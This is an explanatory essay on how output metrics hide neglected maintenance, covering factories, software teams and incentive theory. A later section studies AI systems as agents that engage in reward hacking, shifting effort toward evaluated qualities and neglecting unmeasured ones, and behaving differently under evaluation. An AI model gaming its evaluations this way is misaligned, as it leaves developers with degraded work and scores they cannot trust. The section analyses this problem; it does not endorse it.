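# Whether productivity metrics reveal system health when maintenance goes unmeasured

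## What do productivity metrics count, and what is system health?

Organisations usually judge a factory, a hospital ward or a software team by output metrics, which are counts or rates of what a system produces in a period, such as units shipped, cases handled or parts per hour. These figures seldom include the work that keeps the system able to produce (inspection, repair, training, record-keeping). A manager who reads them learns how much the system produced but has to guess what condition it is in. How accurate that guess can be is an old question in manufacturing, and it now matters to software teams and people who run AI systems as well.

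For example, a shop that makes metal parts normally stops each machine on a schedule to clean it, replace worn components and check its alignment. One month, the manager cancels the servicing to fill a large order and runs the machines during those hours instead. The shop reports record output. The report is accurate, since the customer gets the parts, but it doesn't show that every machine is now a month overdue for service.

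Thomas and Weiss (2020) call this kind of scheduled servicing preventive maintenance in *Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Reactive maintenance comes after a machine has stopped or begun to turn out bad parts, and predictive maintenance follows warning signs such as heat, noise or vibration. According to Thomas and Weiss, maintenance usually means downtime, planned or unplanned. This explains the good month, since the planned stops disappear at once and the unplanned ones come later, after a lag known as the grace period.

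Thomas and Weiss surveyed American manufacturers in *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery*. The quarter of plants that relied most on reactive maintenance had 3.3 times more downtime than the quarter that relied on it least. When they instead split the 71 usable responses in half, the half that relied less on reactive maintenance had 52.7% less unplanned downtime. Both figures are associations in a small sample, and the cause could run backwards, since a plant with failing machines has to do more reactive repair whatever its policy.

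### Health, capability and maintenance

Engineers already distinguish a system's condition from its results. In *Rethinking System Health Management*, Balaban, Johnson and Kochenderfer (2019) describe the main goal of health management as preserving a system's ability to function as intended, while other fields (control, planning and scheduling) deal with meeting its operational objectives. They argue that engineers should handle both within one framework. This makes sense in the machine shop, because how hard an operator runs a machine affects how fast it degrades.

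System health is a system's ability to keep delivering at an acceptable cost, including under ordinary disturbances. The definition includes cost because an organisation can sustain almost any output for a while by spending enough. It includes disturbances because systems with the same output can differ in how well they cope with them. For example, two shops may each make ten parts an hour, but one has a spare motor and three people who can set up the lathe, while the other has no spare and only one such person. The second shop is more likely to lose output when a motor fails or someone falls ill.

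Capability is narrower. It is the stock of working equipment, sound code, skill and knowledge that sets how much an hour of work yields.

Maintenance is work that preserves or restores capability. The International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary entry *maintenance* (2015) defines it similarly, as all technical and management actions meant to keep an item able to perform as required, or to restore that ability. Management actions are included, so drawing up a service schedule is maintenance too. In a software team or a hospital, maintenance includes review, documentation, monitoring and retraining. Maintenance is unmeasured if it appears in no figure used to judge or reward the people or AI systems doing it.

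The line between maintenance and improvement is less clear. An American accounting definition that the National Academies quote excludes from maintenance any work that expands an asset's capacity or upgrades it to serve significantly greater needs. Management researchers often don't make this distinction. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001), which drew on more than a dozen company cases, puts scheduled maintenance, training and process improvement into a single category of effort. This grouping matters little for interpreting an output figure, because all of these activities take hours away from production now and any benefit comes later.

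### Output is a flow and condition is a stock

A flow occurs over a period of time, like the 1,600 parts a shop makes in June. A stock exists at a moment and carries over to the next, like the condition of the lathe's bearings on 30 June. The parts count restarts from zero in July, but the bearings are as worn as they were at the end of June.

Repenning and Sterman treat capability as a stock. Investment adds to it, and without regular attention it drains away as machines wear, designs become obsolete and procedures go out of date. This loss can be invisible from outside. In a worked example by Balaban and colleagues, a system's health starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 at each time step, so it fails after 20 steps. Someone who checks only whether the system still runs would see no difference between step 2 and step 19.

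Undone work also accumulates as a stock. FASAB's *SFFAS 42* (2020), an accounting standard for US federal agencies, calls this stock deferred maintenance and repairs, which it defines as work that an agency should have done or had scheduled but put off to a later period. The machine shop ended its record month with deferred maintenance, and most shops have no account for recording it.

### The output identity

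The connection between the flow and the stock is a single multiplication:

**output = time spent producing × capability**

For manufacturing, Repenning and Sterman express net usable output as labour hours multiplied by usable units per labour hour. If capability means usable units per hour, the equation is true by definition and doesn't explain causes. It does show that a rise in output could come from more labour hours, greater capability or both.

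Suppose the shop pays for 200 hours of work a month. The figures below are invented, and the share of time spent on servicing is large to keep the numbers round.

| Month | Hours producing | Hours servicing | Good parts per producing hour | Parts made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 | 40 | 10 | 1,600 |
| Servicing skipped | 200 | 0 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Better tools, servicing done | 160 | 40 | 12.5 | 2,000 |
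| Servicing skipped for a long time, machines worn | 200 | 0 | 8 | 1,600 |

The shop makes 2,000 parts in each of two months. In one it has better tools and maintains them, and in the other it has stopped maintaining the old ones. It makes 1,600 parts in each of the remaining two months, but in one of those the machines have lost a fifth of their capability. A reader who saw only the last column couldn't tell the months in each pair apart.

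The usual refinement is to divide output by paid hours, which gives labour productivity. This doesn't help here, because all four months have 200 paid hours. Productivity is 8, 10, 10 and 8 parts an hour, so the first month of skipped servicing shows a 25% gain. Dividing by the hours spent producing works better because it gives capability, which is 10, 10, 12.5 and 8 parts an hour, but it requires an honest record of how people split their time. Even with that record, the figure gives no warning in the first month of skipped servicing, when capability is still 10 and the only sign of trouble is the zero in the servicing column.

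Productive hours can rise for reasons that a manager cannot tell apart. Repenning and Sterman note that lengthening the working week by 20% might raise output by 20%, but only for as long as the overtime lasts. They also give a hypothetical example of a manager who pressures workers to find six more productive hours a week each. Workers get two of the hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and the other four by cutting training, experiments and process improvement. The manager, who cannot see this split, observes a gain worth six hours and credits all of it to the pressure, overstating its effect by a factor of three. The same error can occur whenever a manager sees output but not how workers spend their time.

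### Effort that leaves maintenance, and effort that enters it unseen

In the examples so far, effort has moved from maintenance to production, a case of effort substitution, and the system's output has looked better than its health. Effort can also move from production to maintenance without anybody recording it.

Suppose the shop's bearings begin to fail, and two machinists work a combined 30 unpaid hours a month, on Saturdays, to keep the machines running. The shop still records 160 hours of production, 40 hours of servicing and 1,600 parts, as in the ordinary month. The machinists are doing hidden repair work, which is unrecorded effort that corrects faults and so keeps the output metric steady. The 1,600 parts now take 230 hours of work instead of 200, and the shop depends on two people's weekends. Its health has declined even though its capability has not, because health includes what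 it takes to maintain that capability.

Unrecorded maintenance can also make a system look worse than it is. Suppose the machinists spend 20 of their 160 production hours rebuilding a troublesome machine and log the time as production. They make 1,400 parts in the remaining 140 hours. The manager divides by 160, gets 8.75 parts an hour, and concludes that the shop is declining, even though the rebuild left the machine in better condition.

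The table sets the direction of maintenance effort against the direction of the output metric.

| | Output metric rises | Output metric falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Maintenance effort falls** | A shop cancels servicing and runs its machines through the freed hours. *Likely misreading:* the staff have become more productive. | After many months without servicing, machines break down and spoil parts. *Likely misreading:* the staff have slackened and need more pressure. |
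| **Maintenance effort rises** | A year of regular servicing has cut the number of breakdowns. *Likely misreading:* the machines are fine now, so the shop can reassign the people who service them. | A shop stops working machines to catch up on overdue servicing. *Likely misreading:* the servicing programme is a waste of money. |

The two cells in a row often show the same decision at different times. A shop that cancels servicing starts on the left of the top row and gradually moves right, while a shop that catches up on overdue servicing starts on the right of the bottom row and may move left. Repenning and Sterman simulated both policies and found both patterns, which they call "better-before-worse" and "worse-before-better".

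British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted a new maintenance programme in 1994, and maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. A manager who judged the programme on those months would have had good reason to stop it. Later, the average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58, and the refinery set 34 production records. Repenning and Sterman draw these results from conference papers about the programme and from personal communication, and they offer no comparison refinery. The staff also worked under a threat of closure for part of the time, which may explain some of the improvement, but it is hard to attribute a nearly fivefold increase in the time between pump failures to morale alone.

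It can be hard to tell which row a system belongs in, even from its maintenance budget. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, per dollar of plant value, than the leaders of its industry, yet its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. Repenning and Sterman explain that cost cuts in the industry had reduced planned maintenance, so breakdowns had multiplied and mechanics were spending their days on urgent repairs. Du Pont's total maintenance effort was high because it did too little preventive work. Measuring total maintenance spending therefore doesn't make up for what the output figure leaves out.

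### Pull requests, code review and technical debt

Software has its own versions of these terms. Programmers on a shared project usually make a change in a separate copy of the code, then open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the main copy. GitHub, a company that hosts many such projects, describes the next steps in its guide *About pull requests*. Colleagues read the changed lines and comment on them, automated tests run, the programmer revises, and somebody merges the result once the required reviews and checks are complete. The reading and commenting is called code review. Rework is any change the programmer has to make to bring the work up to standard after first submitting it.

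Merged pull requests are easy to count, and they give a team an output metric much like the machine shop's. Code review is maintenance that catches faults before they reach the main code, but reviewers get no merged change of their own for the time it takes.

Technical debt is the extra work created later by code or design choices that save time now. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report on a financial program, where he likened shipping first-draft code to borrowing. A little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Otherwise, any time the team spends working around the imperfect code is interest. He noted that immature code may work fine and completely satisfy the customer, so the debt can grow without complaints from outside the team.

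Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, gives a numerical example. A new feature would take four days in well-organised code but takes six in a muddle, and Fowler calls the extra two days interest. Cleaning up the muddle takes five days. If the team builds only one feature, cleaning up first takes nine days in total, compared with six without the cleanup. For three similar features, the totals are 17 days with the cleanup and 18 without, and each further feature saves another two days. Fowler warns that a team can only estimate these quantities, and not very accurately.

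Muddled code hinders programmers only when they have to change it, unlike a worn bearing in a lathe, which causes problems whenever the machine runs. Fowler advises leaving ugly but stable code alone and being strict about the parts that change often. The health of a software system therefore depends partly on what its owners will want to do with it next, which a count of past merges doesn't measure.

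## Why does effort leave work that nobody measures?

In the machine shop, servicing stopped because the manager cancelled it. It can also dwindle without an order if other work pays the people who do it better. Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the shop's owner) relies on an agent (here a machinist) whose effort she can't fully observe. In the standard theory, the agent had a single task, so pay affected only how hard he worked. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an agent with several tasks, where pay also affects how he divides his attention among them. In one example, a production worker has to make goods and care for his machine. Paying him a piece rate, or a set amount for each unit made, may lead him to neglect the machine.

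### The two-task model

The agent decides how much effort to put into each task, at a private cost that climbs more steeply the more he does. The principal benefits from both tasks but observes only a signal of the first, equal to the effort on it plus random error. She offers a fixed sum plus a rate b for each unit of the signal. The agent picks the efforts that leave him best off after his costs and the risk in his pay, and the principal sets b with his response in mind. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate, provided the agent does some of both tasks:

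**b = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))**

B₁ and B₂ are the principal's marginal gains from the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly the marginal cost of each task rises. The agent's risk aversion is r, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. The denominator reflects an older result that a principal should tie pay less closely to performance when the measure is noisy.

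The numerator matters more here. C₁₂ is how much doing more of one task raises the cost of an extra unit of the other. If it is positive, the tasks compete for the agent's effort, and the best rate on the measured task falls below what that task is worth. If it is negative, doing one task makes the other easier, and the best rate goes up.

The formula has no term for how much one task raises the value of the other to the principal, here the shop's owner. Good upkeep may make every hour of production more valuable to the owner, but that doesn't give the machinist a reason to do it.

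### A worked example

A simple cost function shows the effect in numbers. Let p be production, m maintenance, and k the degree to which they compete:

**cost = ½(p² + m²) + k·p·m**

The machinist earns b per unit of production and nothing for maintenance. He still values maintenance at v = 1 per unit, perhaps because he takes pride in his machine. He adds effort to each task until the next unit costs him as much as it brings in, so b = p + k·m and v = m + k·p. Solving the two equations gives:

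**p = (b − k·v)/(1 − k²) and m = (v − k·b)/(1 − k²)**

These hold for k between −1 and 1, as long as both answers are positive. The table shows what happens when the owner raises the piece rate from 1 to 1.5.

| How the tasks interact | Production | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| They are independent (k = 0) | 1 → 1.5 | 1 → 1 |
| Each makes the other easier (k = −0.5) | 2 → 2.67 | 2 → 2.33 |

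When the tasks compete (k = 0.5), the pay rise doubles production and halves maintenance, and at a piece rate of 2 maintenance reaches zero. When each task makes the other easier (k = −0.5), both rise. The owner can therefore take a jump in output after a pay rise as a sign of less maintenance if k is positive and more if it is negative. If k is zero, the owner can't infer anything about maintenance from the jump.

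In the shop, k is probably positive because a machinist has to stop the lathe to service it. In software, k could be positive or negative. A programmer who has just finished a change can document it with little effort while the details are fresh, but reviewing a colleague's code takes time away from writing her own.

The extra output may not be worth having. Suppose the owner gains 2 from each unit of either task and can measure production exactly. With k = 0.5, the best piece rate under the formula is 1. If she raises it to 1.5, the joint gain (her benefit plus the value the worker puts on maintenance, minus his cost) falls from 2.67 to 2.50, even though the parts count doubles.

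Output can rise with skill as well as pay. A more skilled machinist who finds every task half as hard would do twice as much production and twice as much upkeep, even with k = 0.5. An owner who compares workers may therefore find that those with higher output also do more upkeep, even though raising one worker's piece rate would increase that worker's output and reduce their upkeep.

A tool that helps only with production has a different effect from skill. Suppose it cuts the p² part of the cost by a quarter and the piece rate stays at 1. Production rises from 0.67 to 1 and maintenance falls from 0.67 to 0.5. The owner hasn't changed anyone's incentives, but the measured task has become easier and has drawn effort away from maintenance.

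### When a flat wage beats any piece rate

Setting k to 1 turns the cost into ½(p + m)², so the cost depends only on the total amount of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume this kind of cost for their best-known result. They add that people will do some work without incentive pay, because they enjoy working up to a point. Up to that point, a worker on a flat wage doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he is willing to follow instructions.

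Their example is a contractor renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and they assume the job is worthless to her without that attention. If she pays a bonus for speed, he puts all his effort into speed and the job is worthless. If she penalises speed, he neglects the schedule. If she pays a fixed sum, he works for as long as he finds it agreeable and divides his time as she asks. The fixed sum is the best of the three, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk and however accurately she can measure the finishing date.

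The result depends on the unmeasured task being essential. An unserviced lathe keeps making parts for months, so maintenance isn't essential over a single quarter, and a piece rate may well look better than a flat wage. Maintenance is more plausibly essential over the lathe's whole life. An owner who judges pay schemes by quarterly output could therefore choose the piece rate for reasons that seem sound at the time.

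Many jobs that involve maintenance have no piece rate. In a review of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) notes that the theory predicts this, since employers should avoid explicit pay-for-performance in complex jobs where people can easily shift effort between activities. But the incentive b needn't be money. Publicly ranking programmers by merged changes, or promoting those at the top of the ranking, also makes one task more rewarding than the others.

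Distortion can arise even with a single task. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) modelled contracts that reward something other than the principal's objective. He found that they generally fail to produce the best possible effort, even when the agent is indifferent to risk, and that the damage depends on how the measure relates to the objective. For example, a machinist may be most useful running the lathe on some days and stopping it before a bearing fails on others, but a parts count rewards him for running it on both. The count could follow the shop's profits closely over a year and still reward the wrong choice on the days that matter most for the machine.

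### Giving the worker the machine

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is ownership. They divide the value of work into current receipts and the change in the equipment's value, and assume that nobody can measure that change well enough to pay for it. An employee on a piece rate then has no reason to look after the equipment, so the firm should pay a flat wage. A contractor who owns the equipment bears the loss if it deteriorates, so his customer can safely pay him by output. In the worked example, ownership raises v.

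Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast food, where chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept what remained, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. But a worker who owns his machine takes on risk, because his income depends on its resale value as well as on his work. They find that employment becomes the better arrangement when workers are more averse to risk or the asset's value is more uncertain.

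Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, tested the idea on American trucks. A truck wears least at a steady, moderate speed, but a driver may prefer to drive fast and take longer breaks. Carriers traditionally knew little more than whether the truck had arrived on time. A driver who owns his truck pays for the wear, but he can refuse a return load the carrier has arranged, which makes scheduling harder. In the late 1980s carriers began to fit on-board computers that recorded speed, acceleration and engine use. If drivers had owned their trucks partly because ownership discouraged careless driving, driver ownership should have declined where the computers spread.

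Baker and Hubbard compared census surveys of 19,308 tractor-trailers in 1987, when almost none had on-board computers, and 35,204 in 1992. The share driven by their owners fell from 14.6% to 10.1%. Among trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base, where drivers have the most freedom to speed and then rest, the share fell from 21.1% to 13.9%.

The surveys didn't follow individual trucks, so Baker and Hubbard grouped them by state, product, trailer and distance, and compared how each group changed. Driver ownership fell most in the groups that adopted the most computers. A rise in adoption from zero to 20% went with an 8% fall in the owner-driven share, or 15% on long hauls. On this estimate, the computers account for slightly more than a quarter of the total decline. A second method uses differences in adoption between types of cargo, because carriers of petroleum, for example,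 had reasons to fit computers that were unrelated to who owned the truck. With this method, the computers account for about half of the decline.

These estimates come from the 426 groups that had both kinds of driver in both years. When Baker and Hubbard ran a simpler linear analysis on all 3,676 groups, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They explain that nearly half the groups had no owner-drivers in either year, so owner-drivers' share could not fall in those groups. Their explanation is reasonable, and an adjusted analysis of all the groups did find an effect, but the size of the effect is less certain than the main figures suggest.

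The surveys also didn't record how people drove, so the closest evidence is fuel economy. On long hauls, company drivers whose trucks had a trip recorder, the simpler kind of computer, got 0.29 more miles per gallon than company drivers without a computer. For owner-drivers the gain was 0.13. Better maintenance data should help both groups equally, so the gap suggests that company drivers drove more carefully once the carrier could check. But the gap is significant only at the 10% level, and it doesn't appear for the more advanced computers. The study gives fairly good evidence that firms have drivers own their trucks partly to protect the equipment, and do so less once they can measure how drivers treat it. It doesn't directly show that piece rates wear machines out.

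A firm that can't measure the upkeep of its machines or sell them to its workers can still divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two identical workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other those that are hardest. The employer can then strongly reward performance on the easily measured tasks without drawing effort away from the others. A shop might pay its operators by the part and its mechanics a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that this doesn't work when speed and care belong to the same task. For example, an operator can still run a lathe too hard even if a mechanic services it.

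### AI systems as the agents

Generative AI can act as a production tool like the one in the worked example. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contestants who divide their effort between creative work, which depends on expertise, and "mechanistic" work, which follows rules and gets a large boost from AI. Both raise the score, but the organiser wants only the creative work. In the model, as AI improves, contestants shift their effort from creative to mechanistic work until scores no longer separate able contestants from weak ones. The paper also analyses nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. Able contestants used more creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of mechanistic techniques. The competitions predate ChatGPT, so the results fit the model's account of weak AI but can't test its prediction for strong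 AI.

An AI system can also be the agent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) draws this parallel for systems whose developers specified an objective poorly or incompletely. The developer is the principal, and the objective or reward function takes the place of the pay scheme.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a world with limited resources in which a person cares about L attributes but the system's reward covers only J of them (J < L). They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising this reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. This claim is stronger than Holmstrom and Milgrom's because it concerns unlimited loss as well as misdirected effort.

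A small invented case shows why the claim needs conditions. A system divides 10 units of a resource between production and maintenance, and is rewarded only for production. If the owner's utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two amounts, an even split gives 3.22, a split of 9.9 and 0.1 gives about zero, and utility keeps falling without limit as maintenance approaches zero. If utility is instead the sum of the square roots, an even split gives 4.47 and utility never drops below 3.16. Whether neglect is catastrophic or merely wasteful therefore depends on whether the loss is limited, as it is for a worn lathe that the shop can replace.

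Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the outcome can improve if the reward can refer to every attribute, or if the person can revise the reward over time. The second change is like an owner adding servicing to the bonus scheme once she notices the wear, and it requires her to notice in time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places their paper among several that propose limiting how far a system optimises a flawed objective.

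Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems more directly. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting gaps in the evaluation without doing what the developer wanted. Their main result uses four assumptions. Quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the system's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and its resources are finite. They describe the system as if it gave each dimension a weight:

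- measured dimension: λ·r + (1 − λ)·w
- unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)·w

Here w is how much the developer cares about the dimension, and r is its weight in the evaluation. λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is how far behaviour follows the evaluation rather than the developer's actual aims. Whenever λ is above zero, unmeasured dimensions lose weight relative to measured ones. Because total effort is fixed, any effort the measured dimensions gain must come from other dimensions. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured dimensions never receive more effort than in the ideal allocation, and that the developer ends up worse off.

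For example, if two dimensions matter equally, with w and r both equal to 1, the budget is 10, and quality is the square root of effort, the ideal split is 5 and 5. When λ is 0.5, the measured dimension gets 8 and the unmeasured one gets 2, which makes total quality about 5% lower than the ideal. When λ is 0.9, the split is 9.9 and 0.1, and total quality is about 23% lower than the ideal.

The proof depends heavily on a fixed budget and on the assumption that effort on one dimension improves only that dimension. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the distortion shrinks if careful reasoning improves a measured and an unmeasured quality together, though they argue that it rarely disappears. They also compare the system with an ideal one on the same budget. If the budget in the example triples to 30, the unmeasured dimension gets 6, more than the ideal system gave it on the original budget. A more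 powerful system could therefore neglect maintenance relative to its other work and still do more maintenance than its predecessor.

One of their corollaries appears to be wrong. According to it, a measured dimension gets too little effort whenever its weight in the evaluation is below its true importance. If r in the example is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the measured dimension should therefore receive less than 5. It receives about 7.6, because the unmeasured dimension has lost even more weight and the whole budget is still spent. Developers who used the rule to find neglected qualities would wrongly count this one as neglected.

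Wang and Huang's second proposition concerns agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Their fifth assumption is that each tool adds something to check, and so does a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools. If every pair does, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool then covers at most 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

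Their conclusion that the distortion grows without bound as coverage shrinks doesn't follow from their first result. Suppose 100 dimensions matter equally, λ is 0.5, and each measured dimension has an evaluation weight of 1. Measuring 50 of them lowers total quality by about 5%, while measuring only one lowers it by about 0.5%, because one measured dimension can't draw much effort from the other 99. If the evaluation's total weight instead stays at 100 and falls entirely on the measured dimensions, the pattern reverses, and the loss is about 11% with 50 measured dimensions and 80% with one. The danger comes from putting heavy weight on a few measures, and the five assumptions don't determine how heavy that weight is.

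### Does a trained model have effort to move?

A machinist gets tired and would sometimes rather be elsewhere. A language model has no comparable burden that it must be paid to bear. Training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. Wang and Huang define effort as a share of finite computation and take the "as if" position common in economics, that the model needn't want anything as long as its behaviour fits the equations. They propose to estimate λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation, and to check whether the model divides its tokens (the units of text it processes) consistently as its budget changes. They leave their experiments to future work, so how well the equations fit real models is still unknown.

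A coding model might also leave documentation out of date because its training never rewarded updating it. If the cause is a tight computation budget, a larger one should bring some of the documentation back, as it did in the example, but if training never made updates likely, the model may use the extra computation to write more code.

A machinist who hears that the shop has stopped counting parts can change how he works the next morning, but an AI model's trained habits persist after the developer stops measuring its output, unless somebody retrains it or instructs it differently. A flat wage has no exact counterpart in AI training. The closest equivalent might be leaving the output metric out of training, which would help only if the model already followed instructions about work that nobody scores. The economic model probably predicts which work a system will neglect more reliably than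 how it will respond to a remedy.

### Do professional norms protect unmeasured work?

Nurses, engineers and programmers do a great deal of careful work that nobody counts. They may enjoy it, or think it part of doing the job properly. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this. They assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus for it, and the case for a flat wage depends on people's willingness to work without incentives. But they dispute that this willingness survives a strong reward for something else.

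In the worked example, v is the machinist's professional pride. With k at 0.5 and v at 1, he does 0.67 units of maintenance at a piece rate of 1, half that at 1.5, and none at 2. For him to keep doing 0.67 units at a piece rate of 1.5, v would have to rise to 1.25. The owner can change the piece rate in an afternoon, but professional pride usually takes much longer to build. If the bonus also made the machinist care less about his machine, maintenance would fall further than the table shows.

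Some norms are more like rules than preferences. An engineer may refuse to approve an uninspected machine at any price. If the machinist treats 0.67 units of maintenance as a minimum, raising the piece rate to 1.5 lifts production to 1.17 instead of 1.33, and maintenance doesn't fall. How well norms protect maintenance depends largely on whether they act as rules or preferences, which the theory can't establish. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. The case shows that people can break professional norms, but not how often they do.

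Strong norms can also make output figures harder to interpret. The two machinists followed such a norm when they gave up their Saturdays, and the owner saw no reason to replace the bearings.

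## How long can output rise while the system decays?

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model covers a single period, so it can explain why a machinist on a piece rate neglects his lathe, but not how long the owner will get extra parts before the lathe slows down. That depends on how fast capability declines and on what managers do when output slips. Repenning and Sterman describe the process with four feedback loops, each a chain of causes that leads back to its starting point.

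### Four feedback loops

All four loops involve a gap between the output managers want and the output they get. Such gaps were normal in the companies Repenning and Sterman studied, where demands kept rising and budgets sometimes shrank.

The quickest response is to make people work harder. Managers press for more time on production, output goes up and the gap narrows. Repenning and Sterman call this a balancing loop because it counteracts the gap that triggered it. The pressure can be implicit. At one company, senior vice-presidents often reviewed the performance of individual machines, and the staff understood from this that the machines had to keep running.

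Managers can also help people work smarter by giving them time for training, upkeep and experiments. This loop is also balancing, since greater capability raises output, but it is slow and experiments sometimes fail. Repenning and Sterman put the delay at a few months for simple processes, such as machine yield in a job shop, and several years for product development.

These responses compete once people run out of idle time. Extra production hours then come out of maintenance and improvement, capability falls, the gap widens and managers press harder. This reinvestment loop is reinforcing, meaning that it amplifies change in either direction. A plant that improves its machines meets its targets more easily, which leaves more time for further improvement.

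The shortcuts loop acts quickly because skipping an hour of maintenance frees an hour for production. The gap narrows at once, but capability falls only after a lag, called the grace period. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a software engineer who skips documentation to finish a project on time. She feels the full effect weeks or months later, when she comes back to fix bugs.

Shortcuts and reinvestment together create the capability trap. A team that skips maintenance meets this month's target, but its capability then declines, and the next target requires a bigger shortcut. A manufacturing supervisor at a car company said team leaders had to hit their "pack counts". Even when a fifth of a line's output was scrap, they wouldn't stop to fix the fault, because they could only reach the count by running the line at full speed.

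### A worked simulation

A small model with invented numbers shows how long the grace period can last. K is capability, and m is the share of working time that goes to maintenance:

**output = K × (1 − m)**

**K next period = K × (1 − d) + g × m**

Here d is the share of capability that wears away each period, and g is the capability that a full period of maintenance would add. The shop starts with K = 100, m = 0.2, d = 0.05 and g = 25. It loses five units of capability each period and restores five, so output stays at 80.

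In period 0 the manager halves maintenance to 0.1, and output jumps to 90. Maintenance now restores only 2.5 of the five lost units, so capability falls to 97.5 in period 1 and output falls to 87.75. Output first drops below its old level in period 5 and keeps declining towards 45.

| Period | Maintenance cut to 0.1 | Same cut, slower wear | Maintenance raised to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 70.0 |
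| 5 | 79.8 | 87.8 | 77.9 |
| 7 | 76.4 | 86.9 | 80.6 |
| 10 | 71.9 | 85.7 | 84.0 |
| 26 | 56.9 | 79.7 | 95.8 |
| Long run | 45 | 45 | 105 |

In the slower-wear column, d is 0.01 and g is 5. Output starts at the same level and ends at the same 45, but it doesn't fall below 80 until period 26. If a period is a month, output stays above normal for more than two years. For this cut, the grace period is roughly 0.25 divided by d, so a system that wears a fifth as fast has a grace period about five times as long.

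Output peaks in period 0 and then gradually falls, which an attentive manager might notice. But with slower wear, the first drop is from 90 to 89.55, and ordinary variation in orders or staffing would hide it.

If maintenance is instead raised to 0.3, output drops to 70, passes 80 in period 7 and tends towards 105. The first year's total doesn't show this benefit. After twelve monthly periods with the original rate of wear, the manager who cut maintenance has made 954 units and the one who raised it has made 938. A bonus for the year's total would go to the manager who cut maintenance, even though by the twelfth month that shop is making about 71 units a month and the other about 85.

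The linear form assumes that each extra hour of maintenance adds the same capability, however much the shop already does. As a result, the best long-run maintenance share is one half whatever the values of d and g, which is far too high for most real machines. The form also assumes that wear doesn't depend on how hard the shop runs the machines and that nothing breaks suddenly.

The model also has no inventory. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes a carmaker's electronics plants that held large stocks of half-finished parts so that a breakdown at one machine wouldn't idle the next. The stocks protected labour productivity, but a machine could turn out many defective parts before anyone downstream found one.

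The simulation's most important omission is the manager's reaction. It holds m fixed, so it produces a grace period but no trap, and the shop can always get back to 80 by restoring the old maintenance share.

### Holding output at the target

Suppose instead that the manager insists on 80 units every period and gives maintenance whatever time is left, so that m = 1 − 80/K. With K at 100 this leaves 20% for maintenance, and nothing changes. Then an accident reduces K to 95.

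| Period | Output | Maintenance share | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 15.8% | 95.0 |
| 3 | 80.0 | 13.2% | 92.1 |
| 6 | 80.0 | 8.5% | 87.4 |
| 8 | 80.0 | 2.9% | 82.4 |
| 9 | 79.0 | 0% | 79.0 |

Output is exactly on target for nine periods. In period 9 it misses by one unit, and by then the shop has no maintenance left to cut and has lost more than a fifth of its original capability. If the manager now restores the 20% share for maintenance, output falls to 63, and if he doesn't, output shrinks by 5% every period.

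The same rule builds capability if the shop starts at 105, because making 80 units then leaves more than 20% of the time for maintenance. The reinvestment loop therefore increases capability if the shop starts above the tipping threshold of 100 and reduces it if the shop starts below.

### Why neglect only occasionally ends in disaster

Few managers make up every shortfall in full. *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) models firms that make up only part of it, to explain a conflict in the evidence. Case studies attribute lost skills and industrial accidents to short-term targets, but most large statistical studies in accounting link managing earnings to better performance. Managing earnings is also common. In one survey the paper cites, 78% of executives admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings.

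In the model, a firm divides a fixed number of hours between earning revenue now and building capability. When revenue falls short of what the market expects, managers move hours towards revenue. The firm always recovers if they respond mildly, but a stronger response creates a tipping threshold in capability, which moves closer to the firm's normal level as the response strengthens. Cutting investment in a bad year smooths revenue with little long-run harm when capability is above the threshold, but drives the firm towards failure when capability is below it.

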